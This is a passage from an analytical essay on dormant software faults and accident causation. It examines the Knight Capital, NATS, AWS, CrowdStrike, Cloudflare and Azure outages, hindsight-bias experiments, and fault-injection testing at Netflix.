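Challenger meets much of this standard. In July 1985 the engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice-president of engineering that the second ring could not follow the joint as it opened, and that the result could be "loss of human life". Thiokol had also written down its limit of 0.090 inches. When a ring exceeded it, the engineers and managers found a new explanation and the flights continued. They may have sincerely believed that explanation, as Vaughan would expect, but they could see the fault. The officials at the top could see much less of it. The GPT-4o update does not meet the first part of the standard, because no tester is known to have named the problem. If a thorough search of an organisation's files finds no such warning, that supports the first half of the STELLA report's claim, that nobody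 had recognised the fault, but not the second half, that nobody could have recognised it.

The third item will often be missing for AI systems. Kroll and colleagues note that software tools automatically keep every version of the code, but that outside closely regulated fields such as flight control, teams record their decisions about requirements in ad hoc notes, if at all. At the invented hospital, the version history would show when the engineer set the limit at fifty, but not whether anyone had asked about patients with longer files or what answer they got.

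## Outages caused by code and settings that had lain dormant

A few large software outages have unusually full records. Regulators or the companies worked out what activated each fault, and sometimes when it arose and who could have noticed it. These cases are a better test of the four positions than the invented hospital, because nobody designed them to suit an argument.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

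Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, traced how this happened in an enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013).

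The program was an order router, which took a customer's order, called the parent order, and sent one or more smaller child orders to exchanges. One of its features, Power Peg, used a counter to stop the child orders once the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that, if an order activated Power Peg, the counter would no longer stop the child orders.

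In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange would open on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July a technician installed the code in stages but missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

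When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth still had the old code, so the flag started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send that information to the router, so the router turned 212 parent orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight's staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which started Power Peg on those too. The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to anything that could stop the router.

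The faults that combined that morning had arisen years apart. The unused code had been a hazard for nine years, the misplaced counter for seven, and the missed server for a few days at most.

From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system also sent staff 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. They were a much weaker warning than Roger Boisjoly's memo about Challenger, because they did not describe any harm and nobody is known to have understood them. An episode from October 2011 is better evidence that Knight neglected a known kind of risk. After a weekend test, one trading desk kept using the test data when the market opened, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not examine more broadly whether it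 could stop erroneous orders from any source.

### Does Knight Capital belong on the list of dark debt?

SNAFUcatchers include Knight in their list of ten dark-debt outages. The case fits part of their description, because the danger came from a combination of old code, a reused flag and a missed server, and there is no sign that anyone at Knight had recognised it.

It is much harder to argue that nobody could have recognised the problem. The SEC named three measures that could have exposed it: a second person checking the installation, a retest of Power Peg in 2005, and a procedure for reading the automatic e-mails. Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its market access rule. The SEC was building a case and knew the outcome, but comparing eight servers that are supposed to hold the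 same code is a routine task, and hindsight does not make it look much easier than it was.

Knight had also chosen to leave the code in place, and its engineers could have deleted it at any time after 2003 without changing what the router did. By SNAFUcatchers' own comparison, a known leftover that refactoring can remove is technical debt, so Knight probably does not belong on the list. The failed repair fits the list better, since the staff evidently did not expect removing the new code to spread the problem.

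Reason's account explains this case best. The technician's slip was the active failure, and the latent conditions were the unused code, the missing review procedure and a limit that could not stop anything. An inspector could have found each of these conditions without foreseeing the events of 1 August.

### UK air traffic control, August 2023

On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, NATS, the company that runs en-route air traffic control in the UK, could no longer process flight plans automatically. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

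The trigger was a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. A flight plan lists waypoints, which are named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, the body that coordinates air traffic across Europe, added more waypoints to the plan and passed it on. A program at NATS then had to find the part of the route in UK airspace.

The program correctly found the point where the aircraft would enter UK airspace. It then searched for an exit point that was also in the airline's original plan. Eurocontrol had added the first two candidates, SITET and ETRAT, so the program rejected them. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. The program accepted it because DVL also appeared in the airline's plan, but there the code referred to Devil's Lake in North Dakota. As a result, the aircraft appeared to leave UK airspace long before it entered.

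The program treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself to keep false information from controllers, as its designers had intended. A backup system took over, but it ran the same software and received the same plan, so it stopped too. Both were down within about 20 seconds. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with 800 in a typical busy hour.

Restarting the system did not help, because the messaging system that supplied the plans kept each one in a queue until the program confirmed processing it. The program never confirmed this one, so the plan came back after every reconnection and stopped the program again. The engineer who could carry out a full restart was on call at home and needed an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS brought in the software's manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, only after four hours. By its own estimate, the manufacturer found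 the solution within 30 minutes, because its engineers understood the connection between the two systems better than anyone at NATS. Automatic processing resumed almost six hours after the failure.

The panel at first understood that the fault dated from 2018, when the program entered service. NATS had required the software to handle duplicate waypoint names, a well-known problem in aviation, but Frequentis Comsoft missed that logic when writing the code. Both companies argued that nobody could reasonably have found the fault beforehand, because the program had processed over 15 million flight plans without this combination occurring.

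New information from NATS in July 2024 changed this account. NATS had tested the original 2018 software and found that it would have kept running when it received the flight plan. The old version also lacked the rule about duplicates, but a separate check would have caught the nonsensical result, and the software would have set the plan aside for a person and continued processing the rest. The manufacturer rewrote much of the software in 2021 for a change in Scottish airspace, and the new version lacked this check, which NATS had not known existed.

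So the missing rule was harmless for about three years before becoming dangerous for about two. This weakens the argument from 15 million plans, because many of them presumably passed through the older version, and their success shows little about the newer one. The companies do have a point that testing could easily have missed the fault. The failure required duplicate names on both sides of UK airspace, one in the airline's plan and the other only in Eurocontrol's version, and no usable exit point in the airline's plan, so a simple test with two identical names could have passed. But a reviewer who compared the code line by line with NATS's written requirement could have seen that the rule was missing without a clever test.

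STAMP explains the size of this failure better than the other positions. An analyst who knew nothing about Deauville could still have set the constraint that one odd plan among hundreds should not stop the others. The panel also concluded that the system should have been able to quarantine the plan. NATS replied that stopping was the safest response because the software could not determine whether one plan or many were affected. Stopping did work as a safety measure, since nobody reported a safety incident resulting directly from the failure. The backup had a common-cause weakness, which NATS and the manufacturer had accepted because the backup was mainly meant to cover hardware failures.

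The check lost in 2021 is closer to dark debt, because NATS had been depending on that safeguard without knowing it existed.

### Amazon Web Services, October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, its database service DynamoDB became unreachable in northern Virginia, and the resulting disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the disruption to a latent race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes happen to act in a particular order.

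The fault was in the automation that maintained DynamoDB's entries in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names into the numerical addresses that computers use. One program, the Planner, regularly wrote plans that assigned traffic to machines. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies worked independently in separate locations so that the failure of one would not stop the updates. Before applying a plan, each Enactor checked once that it was newer than the plan already in use. That night the following happened:

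1. One Enactor made this check, began work and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The second Enactor began its routine clean-up, which deleted plans much older than the one it had just applied.
4. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was by now out of date.
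5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now the plan in use, and with it every numerical address for DynamoDB in the region.

The deletion also left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to correct them by hand. They identified the source within 50 minutes, but some of their internal tools had also failed and had to be fixed before the repair could continue. They restored the records after about two and a half hours.

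Most of the disruption came afterwards. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual computers, uses DynamoDB to keep track of its physical machines. While DynamoDB was unreachable, EC2 gradually lost its claims on these machines and could not start new virtual computers on them. When DynamoDB recovered, EC2 tried to renew so many claims at once that they expired before it could finish, and it queued them again. AWS had no established procedure for this, but its engineers cleared the queues by limiting incoming work and restarting some servers. A backlog of network updates then left some new virtual computers without connections, and automatic health checks repeatedly removed working equipment from service.

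AWS did not say how long the race condition had existed. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, points out that AWS also did not explain exactly what had slowed the first Enactor. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether similar delays had nearly caused the same failure before.

This is the best example of dark debt among the cases here. Independent copies, a check of each plan's age and a clean-up of old plans are all sensible precautions, and they became dangerous only in combination. But programmers know the general mistake of relying on a check that may have gone out of date, so Reason's advice to look for types of weakness might have helped even here. A reviewer could have asked how long each check's result stayed valid, even without predicting that a slow Enactor and a clean-up would coincide.

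### Three more outages

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike sent more than 8 million Windows computers into a cycle of restarts, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that in February the company had added a type of detection rule with 21 fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20 values. For five months every rule of this type had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value. All 12 automated test cases had the same wildcard. The July update contained the first rule that used the field. When the software tried to read a 21st value, it went past the end of its list and crashed the computer.

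CrowdStrike had a program that checked new rules, but that program also assumed 21 values. Releasing such rules in stages would have confined the damage to fewer machines, but the company did not do this.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large number of websites, had its worst outage since 2019 on 18 November 2025. A machine-learning model that it used to recognise automated visitors depended on a file of features, the traits by which the model judged each request. Cloudflare (2025) describes how engineers changed the permissions on a database to improve security. A query that built the file then began to return duplicate entries, because its author had assumed that it would see only one set of tables. The software had a limit of 200 features, which looked generous when it used about 60. The new file exceeded the limit, and the program that handled the traffic crashed.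 (Cloudflare also describes the file as having doubled in size, which would not by itself take 60 features past 200.)

Every five minutes the database produced a good file or a bad one, depending on which part of the database ran the query, so the network kept recovering and failing again. The engineers at first suspected an attack, and they grew more suspicious when Cloudflare's status page, which ran on separate equipment, went down by coincidence. Most traffic was flowing normally about three hours after the trouble began.

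The most recent case is an outage of about five hours in July 2026 in one of the western US regions of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026), a commentary that quotes Microsoft's own review, describes what happened. Engineers had started a repair on one optical network device. A program listed the equipment that the repair would affect, and it wrongly included every such device on the way out of a data centre. A safety check was supposed to confirm that one of two routes would stay open, but it examined each device separately and approved them all, because its designers had never expected a request to cover the whole data centre. The data centre lost its connection to the outside, and the automatic rollback failed because it needed that same connection, a circular dependency of the kind SNAFUcatchers calls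 a strange loop.

### The cases compared

The SEC and CrowdStrike named the checks in their rows of the table. The other checks are inferences from the reports and the companies' repairs.

| Case | How long the fault lay dormant | Trigger | One component or an interaction? | Check then available | Earlier warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Nine years for the unused code, seven for the counter, days for the missed server | First orders with the reused flag | Interaction | Comparing the eight servers | 97 e-mails that morning, and a related loss in 2011 |
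| UK air traffic control, 2023 | Since 2018, but able to stop the system only since 2021 | One flight plan with a duplicate name | A missing rule in one program; the long outage needed an interaction | Comparing the code with the written requirement | The requirement itself mentioned duplicate names |
| AWS, 2025 | Not published | One unusually slow Enactor | Interaction | Delaying one Enactor in a test | None reported |
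| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Five months | First rule to use the 21st field | Interaction between a definition and the code | Counting the fields, or testing without a wildcard | None reported |
| Cloudflare, 2025 | Not published | Change of database permissions | Interaction | Checking the file's size before sending it out | None reported |
| Azure, 2026 | Not published | Repair of one device | Interaction | Testing the safety check on a whole data centre | None in the passages quoted |

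Five of the six failures started from an interaction, which supports the view of SNAFUcatchers and Leveson that inspecting parts one at a time is not enough. But an ordinary check could have exposed at least one part of each interaction, so Reason's argument fits these failures better than the word "interaction" suggests.

The checks in the table would have been harder in practice than they look. On the day of the outage, CrowdStrike wrote a program to compare the number of fields, which it used to confirm that no other type of rule had the wrong number. That was easy once the engineers knew what to count. Before the outage, the comparison would have been one of a great many possible checks, most of which would have found nothing.

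Safeguards contributed to five of these outages. The checks at AWS, CrowdStrike and Azure let something dangerous through. At NATS and Cloudflare, a protective response to bad data did far more damage than the data could have done alone. This fits Cook's claim that defences carry faults of their own. Such faults may be especially easy to miss, because the part of a safeguard that handles extreme cases seldom runs. Willison quotes a similar example from Google's report on an outage in June 2025. Blank fields in a policy reached code that could not handle them, which crashed the program in every region.

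A fault's age depends mainly on when something triggers it, so age is a poor measure of how well hidden the fault was. Knight's unused code lay dormant for nine years because nothing activated it, though anyone who read the server's files could have found it. The CrowdStrike mismatch lasted five months and was also easy to find by counting.

No single position best explains every outage. Reason's position explains Knight and CrowdStrike best. Dark debt fits AWS and, a little less well, Cloudflare, where the query and the limit had each seemed reasonable. STAMP fits UK air traffic control and Azure. At Azure, the rule that one route must stay open was clear, but the program meant to enforce it could not detect the combined effect of its own approvals. The reports describe too little of people's everyday work to test FRAM.

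The cases give only limited support to the fourth position, that people knew. Only two show some sign of earlier knowledge, and they are also the only two that outsiders investigated. AWS, CrowdStrike, Cloudflare and Microsoft wrote their own accounts, and a company has little reason to disclose that it ignored an engineer's memo. So the empty entries in the last column may be empty because the companies left out what their staff knew.

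### The faults that never fired

Every fault in the table was eventually triggered, at a company large enough for the failure to attract attention and willing or obliged to explain it. An engineer therefore can't tell from these cases how often dormant faults cause outages. Suppose 1,000 trading firms kept old code on their servers in 2012 and only Knight lost money through it. Old code would then be a small risk that most firms could reasonably tolerate. If Knight had been the only firm that kept old code, the practice would look ruinous, but the public record would be the same.

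For the same reason, they can't show how well the usual checks work. A company whose second technician finds the missed server has no outage and publishes nothing. Surveys of many software failures offer a larger sample, but they still leave out the systems that had the same faults and kept running.

The 2018 version of the UK flight-plan software is a rare exception. It ran for about three years without the rule about duplicate names, but a check that NATS did not know about kept the omission from causing a failure. NATS discovered this only because its engineers went back to test the old version after a later one failed.

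## Whether hidden faults can be identified before an accident

Reason believed that people could find weaknesses like the lost safeguard at NATS before an accident. Larouzee and Le Coze regard this idea, more than the idea that latent conditions exist, as the main contribution of his pathogen metaphor. SNAFUcatchers, however, thought nobody could recognise dark debt until an anomaly revealed it.

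A list of accidents cannot show whether hidden faults can be identified beforehand. To support Reason's claim, inspectors would have to find weaknesses without knowing about any accident, and pick out the few that matter. SNAFUcatchers would need evidence that competent people had searched in the right places, with ordinary methods and reasonable time, and still found nothing. The engineers' surprise at the workshop is weaker evidence, because people are also surprised by faults they never looked for.

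### What people think they would have seen

Most judgements about whether someone could have seen a fault are made after the accident, when knowing the outcome can change them. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured this effect in experiments in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted his paper as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003).

In one of Fischhoff's experiments, 100 students in Jerusalem read a short passage about a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. A fifth of the students read only the passage. The others also read a final sentence that stated one of four outcomes as fact, although three of the four were false. Fischhoff then asked all the students how likely each outcome had been, based on the passage.

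| Outcome | Average estimate from students told no outcome | Average estimate from students told that this outcome had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (true) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff ran six versions of this experiment, using four different events. In all 24 comparisons, students rated an outcome as more likely if they believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Their belief about the outcome also affected which facts they considered important. The passage mentioned that the British officers learned caution only after some sharp defeats. In a second group that read it, students who thought the British had won rated this fact's importance at 5.78 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it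 at 4.11. An investigator who reads old e-mails after an outage could easily misjudge them in the same way.

Some of this change may be sensible, because an outcome is evidence about the situation that produced it. But in a second experiment, Fischhoff told 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated that outcome 9.2 points higher, on average, than students who had never heard it. In a third, 94 students had to guess how students who did not know the outcome had answered. Those who knew an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. The last result is the most relevant to accident inquiries, where investigators must work out what other people could have known.

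Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a web page that tracks replications, lists one success and two failures. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 people, finding an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preprint called *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Their pooled effect across all comparisons was 0.12 standard deviations. The other failure, from 2024, may be an earlier report of the same study, since the two descriptions have nearly the same wording. The size of the bias in these short reading tasks is therefore uncertain. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), cites many later studies that found the bias in other experiments and in real-world settings.

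Knowing the outcome also affects how professionals judge the quality of work. Woods and colleagues describe a 1991 study in which anaesthetists rated the care patients had received. They tended to call the care substandard when the patient came to harm, but accepted identical care when the outcome was neutral.

These experiments give good reason to distrust anyone who calls a fault obvious after an accident, but much weaker reason to think that nobody could have found it. Hindsight mainly distorts judgements about whether somebody should have thought of a particular check. Whether that check would have exposed the fault is usually a matter of fact. For example, counting CrowdStrike's fields would have revealed the mismatch, whatever the person counting knew.

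Warning investigators about the bias has no discernible effect, according to Fischhoff's review. Woods and colleagues report more success with asking people to explain how each of the other outcomes could have happened. The invented hospital could also send its retrieval settings to a pharmacist elsewhere, without mentioning the blood thinner, and ask her what might go wrong. That would be a fairer test of foresight, although sending her those particular settings would give away part of the answer.

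### The same weakness in systems without accidents

Woods and colleagues argue that defects in how people do the work may be much more common than bad outcomes. Redundant equipment absorbs many of these defects, and part of an operator's job is to notice and compensate for the rest. A defect that investigators find after an accident may therefore be just as common where no accident has happened.

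Suppose that investigators find out-of-date procedures in 98% of the organisations that had an accident and in 90% of those that did not. Out-of-date procedures would then do little to distinguish the two groups, although the 98% figure seems damning on its own. The table applies these invented percentages to 10,000 organisations, of which 100 have an accident in a given year.

| | Accident | No accident | Share with an accident |
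|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date procedures | 98 | 8,910 | 1.09% |
| Up-to-date procedures | 2 | 990 | 0.20% |
| All organisations | 100 | 9,900 | 1.00% |

Before an inspector visits, the odds that an organisation will have an accident are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. If she finds out-of-date procedures, the odds become 98 to 8,910, or about 1 to 91. The discovery multiplies the odds by 0.98 / 0.90, an increase of only about 9%, so the inspector has learned very little about whether this organisation is in particular danger. This calculation quantifies Reason's own worry that remote factors are just as common in normal times.

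A weakness can be well worth removing even if it is nearly useless for predicting which organisation will have an accident. The 9% figure compares organisations that have the weakness with the average organisation, and nearly all organisations have it. Organisations with outdated procedures have more than five times the risk of the few whose procedures are up to date. If the procedures cause this difference, updating them everywhere would cut the number of accidents from 100 to about 20.

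Eastern Air Lines seems to have missed this point when it was reassured by other airlines' better record with the same procedure. That record was some evidence that the procedure alone was not enough to cause the shutdowns, but the procedure could still have been one of several things that together caused them. However, organisations with up-to-date procedures are probably better run in other ways too, so the table would exaggerate the benefit of keeping procedures up to date. A real study that found only two accidents among these organisations could not estimate that benefit with any precision.

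So Reason's claim needs two kinds of evidence. An inspector needs to know which weaknesses are much rarer in organisations without accidents, so that she can decide which organisation to worry about. She also needs to know which weaknesses cause harm, even if almost every organisation has them, so that she can decide what to repair.

### What simple tests could have caught

SNAFUcatchers argued that companies already use code review and thorough testing and still have outages. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2014), Yuan, Luo and colleagues examined a similar belief about distributed systems, which spread their work over many machines. The common view was that failures in these systems appear only on large clusters in real use, and are extremely difficult to prevent beforehand because the systems are fault-tolerant and well tested.

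Yuan and colleagues randomly sampled 198 failures that users had reported in five programs for storing or processing large amounts of data. They traced 92% of the catastrophic failures, those in which most or all users lost service or data, to mishandled errors.

An error handler is code that runs when a problem, such as a lost connection, occurs in a program. Suppose the invented hospital's interaction check can't reach its table of dangerous drug pairs. The handler should stop the list, but instead it logs the problem and passes the list on as checked. This fault stays dormant as long as the table is available. A tester could expose it in a few minutes by disconnecting the table.

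The events that activate such a fault can be far more complicated. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (2021), an online summary with the same title as the paper, reports that the failures tended to require an unusual sequence of several events with specific inputs. At the hospital, the table might become unreachable only when an update, a full disk and a burst of requests coincide. The tester doesn't need to know this, because disconnecting the table produces the same error. This strongly supports Reason's view that inspectors can look for a weakness without predicting its trigger.

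The 92% needs careful interpretation, however. Colyer wrote in *Early detection of configuration errors to reduce failure damage* (2016), a post about a later study, that trivial and easily tested mistakes caused "a vast majority" of the catastrophic incidents, which seems to go too far. Some mishandled errors are not trivial, and a simple test can miss one that occurs only when the program is in a rare state. The title of the paper that reported the 92% makes the more modest claim that simple testing can prevent "most" critical failures.

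The study also worked backwards from failures, so it can't show how many error handlers looked just as bad but never caused a failure. Hindsight is less of a problem than in a typical inquiry, because engineers can follow the rule "test what happens after each error" without knowing which error will matter. But the sample covers failures in five programs, so it is weaker evidence about vulnerabilities that arise between products from different companies, such as a log collector and a command recorder. SNAFUcatchers mainly had those cases in mind.

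### Settings that nobody uses until something breaks

Colyer was discussing *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016), which found that many programs do not check their failure-handling settings at startup because they don't need them yet. A mistake in one of these settings can therefore stay dormant until the program tries to recover from some other problem, and then the mistake disables the recovery. Administrators are unlikely to notice it in ordinary use or in their tests.

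Suppose the hospital has a backup copy of the drug table, and someone mistypes its address. The mistake has no effect until the main table fails. Xu and colleagues built a tool that adds start-up checks to a program, which imitate what the program would later do with such settings. At the hospital, the check would try the backup address and find nothing there.

The tool could detect at least 75% of the real errors of this kind that the researchers studied. It also found 37 that nobody had exposed before. Among the software studies considered here, these 37 are the best direct evidence for Reason's position, because the researchers found them without a failure to guide the search. It is unclear how much harm the tool prevented, since some of the 37 might never have mattered. The 75% figure covers only errors the researchers already knew about, and nobody can calculate what share of the unknown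 ones the tool would detect.

A tool like this looks for settings that will not work. The hospital's limit of fifty entries would probably pass, because the program can fetch fifty entries. *Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration in Large Systems* (Hu, Huang and Huang, 2020) studies settings that are valid but make a system unexpectedly slow in real use. Hu, Huang and Huang argue that earlier work concentrated on invalid settings, and that these valid ones are subtle enough to trouble even careful administrators. Their method uses symbolic execution, which analyses code with symbols in place of particular values so that it can consider many possible values together.

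The limit of fifty is similar to these settings, but it makes lists incomplete rather than slow. A tool or a reviewer would need to know that the list must contain every drug the patient should take to recognise the limit as dangerous. Software can compare a setting with a rule, but nobody at the hospital had written that rule down. Leveson's method would have helped, because its first step is to state such rules.

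### The kind of weakness, the fault and the combination

Reason and SNAFUcatchers disagree less than they seem to, because a person can identify three different things before an accident: the kind of weakness, such as an untested error handler; the particular fault, such as the handler that passes unchecked lists; and the combination of events and weaknesses that will cause the harm.

Woods and colleagues give an example from heart surgery. A physician had to complete eleven steps to set up an automatic device that controlled the flow of fluid into a patient. Nothing about the device prompted the ninth step, closing a clip on the tubing, and nothing warned the physician who skipped it. Psychologists know that people tend to forget an isolated step like this, especially when they are busy and interrupted. A designer could therefore have predicted the kind of mistake and identified the step.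 But Woods and colleagues add that researchers have very little ability to predict when or how often such mistakes will happen.

| Example | Kind of weakness | Particular fault | Combination that causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge list | A program leaves out old information without saying so | The limit of fifty entries | A three-week stay, an important note on the first day, and a pharmacist who sees the same entries |
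| Drug interaction check | Code for handling errors that nobody has tested | The handler that passes lists it has not checked | The table becomes unreachable just as a patient's list contains a dangerous pair |
| Device in heart surgery | An isolated step with no prompt or warning | The clip on the tubing | A busy operation, an interruption, and nobody who notices in time |

The kinds of hidden fault are usually the easiest thing to foresee, because engineers have met them before. The STELLA report gives some evidence of this. After each presentation at the workshop, engineers from the other companies made remarks such as "that has happened here". SNAFUcatchers also wrote that people can sometimes anticipate a strange loop. The visitors had just heard the whole story, so hindsight probably made the anomalies seem more familiar than they would have beforehand. But an engineer who recognises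 a problem from her own company is also drawing on experience. The visitors also often asked why things were done in a certain way, which engineers seldom ask when they review their own company's anomalies.

Finding the particular fault is harder, partly because the people who use a system hide its faults by coping with them. Woods and colleagues observed this with clumsy computer equipment in operating rooms and elsewhere. Skilled users worked around its defects, so the designers saw things running smoothly and did not learn that anything was wrong. At the invented hospital, the pharmacist who phones the ward about long stays protects patients from the retrieval limit, but she also keeps the engineers from finding out about it. An engineer who watched her work for a morning might discover the fault before it harmed a patient.

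The combination is the hardest to foresee, and Reason never claimed that people could foresee it reliably. If someone at the hospital raised the limit of fifty or made the missing entries visible, nobody would need to predict which patient would have the fatal combination of notes and dates.

SNAFUcatchers are right that engineers will rarely foresee the sequence of events in the next anomaly. But engineers can test error handlers without foreseeing it, so SNAFUcatchers go too far in concluding that no specific countermeasure exists. As Reason argues, people can often find one of the weaknesses before an accident.

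The disagreement remains for systems in which no single part is faulty. In the Logstash anomaly, recording operators' commands and sending log messages to another machine were both reasonable. The fault was in the connection between them, so an engineer who inspected either program alone would have found nothing to repair. She could still have searched for this general type of weakness by checking whether any program had to wait for another before it could continue.

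The time such a search takes depends on how many examples of that kind the system contains. Suppose there are 2,000 places where one program waits for another, and five of them are dangerous. If software can test each place automatically, engineers can run the search every night. If an engineer has to spend 20 minutes on each, checking them all will take her about 670 hours, or 17 weeks of full-time work. At a company that changes its site twenty times a day, her colleagues could make about 1,700 changes before she finished, and some of those changes would probably add new places to check.

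## What deliberate fault injection finds and misses

An engineer who can't inspect 2,000 connections one by one can break something deliberately and watch how the rest of the system responds. Engineers call this fault injection, or chaos engineering when they run it as experiments on a live system. Netflix popularized the practice with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines during working hours, when staff are there to respond. According to *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017), all Netflix engineers now routinely design their services to survive the loss of a machine.

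### An experiment from start to finish

Basiri and colleagues, who worked at Netflix, describe four steps in a fault injection experiment. Engineers first choose a measure of the system's steady state, meaning its normal behaviour as users experience it. Netflix counts how many videos customers start each second, which follows a predictable daily pattern. The engineers then hypothesise that this measure will stay the same in a control group and an experimental group. Next, they inject a realistic failure, such as a crashed server or a slow connection, into the experimental group only. Finally, they try to disprove the hypothesis by looking for a difference between the groups. They should agree on the hypothesis beforehand and not change it during the experiment, according to *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of the practice.

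The paper's example is Netflix's bookmark service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If the service fails, the result should be only a nuisance, because the app can start the video from the beginning. The paper gives no figures, so the ones below are invented.

Suppose the company has 50 million customers, and its engineers randomly choose an experimental group and a control group of 100,000 each. In ten minutes of a normal evening, about 6,000 people in each group start a video. The two counts usually differ by chance, but seldom by more than about 220. The engineers decide in advance to count a difference above 300 as evidence against the hypothesis, and to stop at once if the experimental group's count falls to half the control group's. Then they make the bookmark service stop responding to requests from the experimental group.

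| | Videos started, control group | Videos started, experimental group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 6,040 | 4,890 | 1,150 |
| After the repair | 5,980 | 5,940 | 40 |

The first difference is far too large to be due to chance. The engineers find that the app waits ten seconds for a bookmark before it starts the video from the beginning, and many viewers give up during the wait. They shorten the wait to half a second and repeat the experiment, and the difference disappears. The first run prevented 1,150 video starts. A real failure of the bookmark service, affecting all 50 million customers, would have prevented about 575,000 in the same ten minutes.

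The invented hospital could hardly do this to its patients. It could send imaginary patients through a copy of its system, though Basiri and colleagues prefer live systems because a copy always differs from the original in some way. The hospital would also need a measure other than the number of lists it produces each hour, because that number would not change if the lists began to omit blood thinners.

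### Too many combinations

Many serious failures need several things to go wrong together, as happened at Knight Capital and AWS. A system with 200 possible faults has 1,313,400 combinations of three (200 × 199 × 198 / 6). Engineers running 100 experiments a day would need about 36 years to test each combination once.

| Faults injected together | Combinations | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2 days |
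| 2 | 19,900 | 199 days |
| 3 | 1,313,400 | About 36 years |
| 4 | 64,684,950 | About 1,770 years |

Engineers therefore have to choose which combinations of faults to inject. If they choose at random, most experiments test harmless combinations. Experts choose better, but Alvaro and Tymon point out in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing* that an expert has to interview every team and then keeps the resulting picture of the system in her head. If Woods' theorem is right, that picture becomes less accurate as the system grows.

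Lineage-driven fault injection tries to automate the expert's reasoning. It works backwards from an outcome that went right to the few combinations of failures that could have prevented it. The version that Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016), in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*, built at Netflix repeats four steps:

1. It records which services took part in a successful request.
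2. It calculates which sets of failures would block every known way of producing that result.
3. It injects one of these sets into a small share of similar requests.
4. If customers get errors, it has found a fault. If they don't, the system must have another way to produce the result, so the program adds that way to its model and returns to step 2.

When someone opens the Netflix app, for example, the system normally reads a ready-made list of films from a cache, a store of saved results. The program predicted that losing the cache might stop the app from opening. In the experiment, the app still opened because another service built the list from several sources. After that, the program disabled the cache only together with something the substitute service needed. If the substitute depended on five services, this would leave five pairs to test instead of the 199 that include the cache.

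Opening the app involves dozens of services and hundreds of points where something could fail. Alvaro and colleagues estimate that testing every combination would take about 2 to the power of 100 experiments. Their program covered the possibilities in just under 200 experiments and found 11 new critical failures that could have stopped customers from watching videos. Several of these failures required a combination of faults.

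This is good evidence that engineers can find dangerous combinations before an outage. But the results were preliminary and came from one kind of request at one company, and nobody knows how many failures the program missed. The program also relies on the same faults always producing the same result. Alvaro and Tymon acknowledge that this ignores timing, which was crucial in the AWS outage. A slow Enactor would have been harmless on most nights, so the program could have ruled it out after one harmless test.

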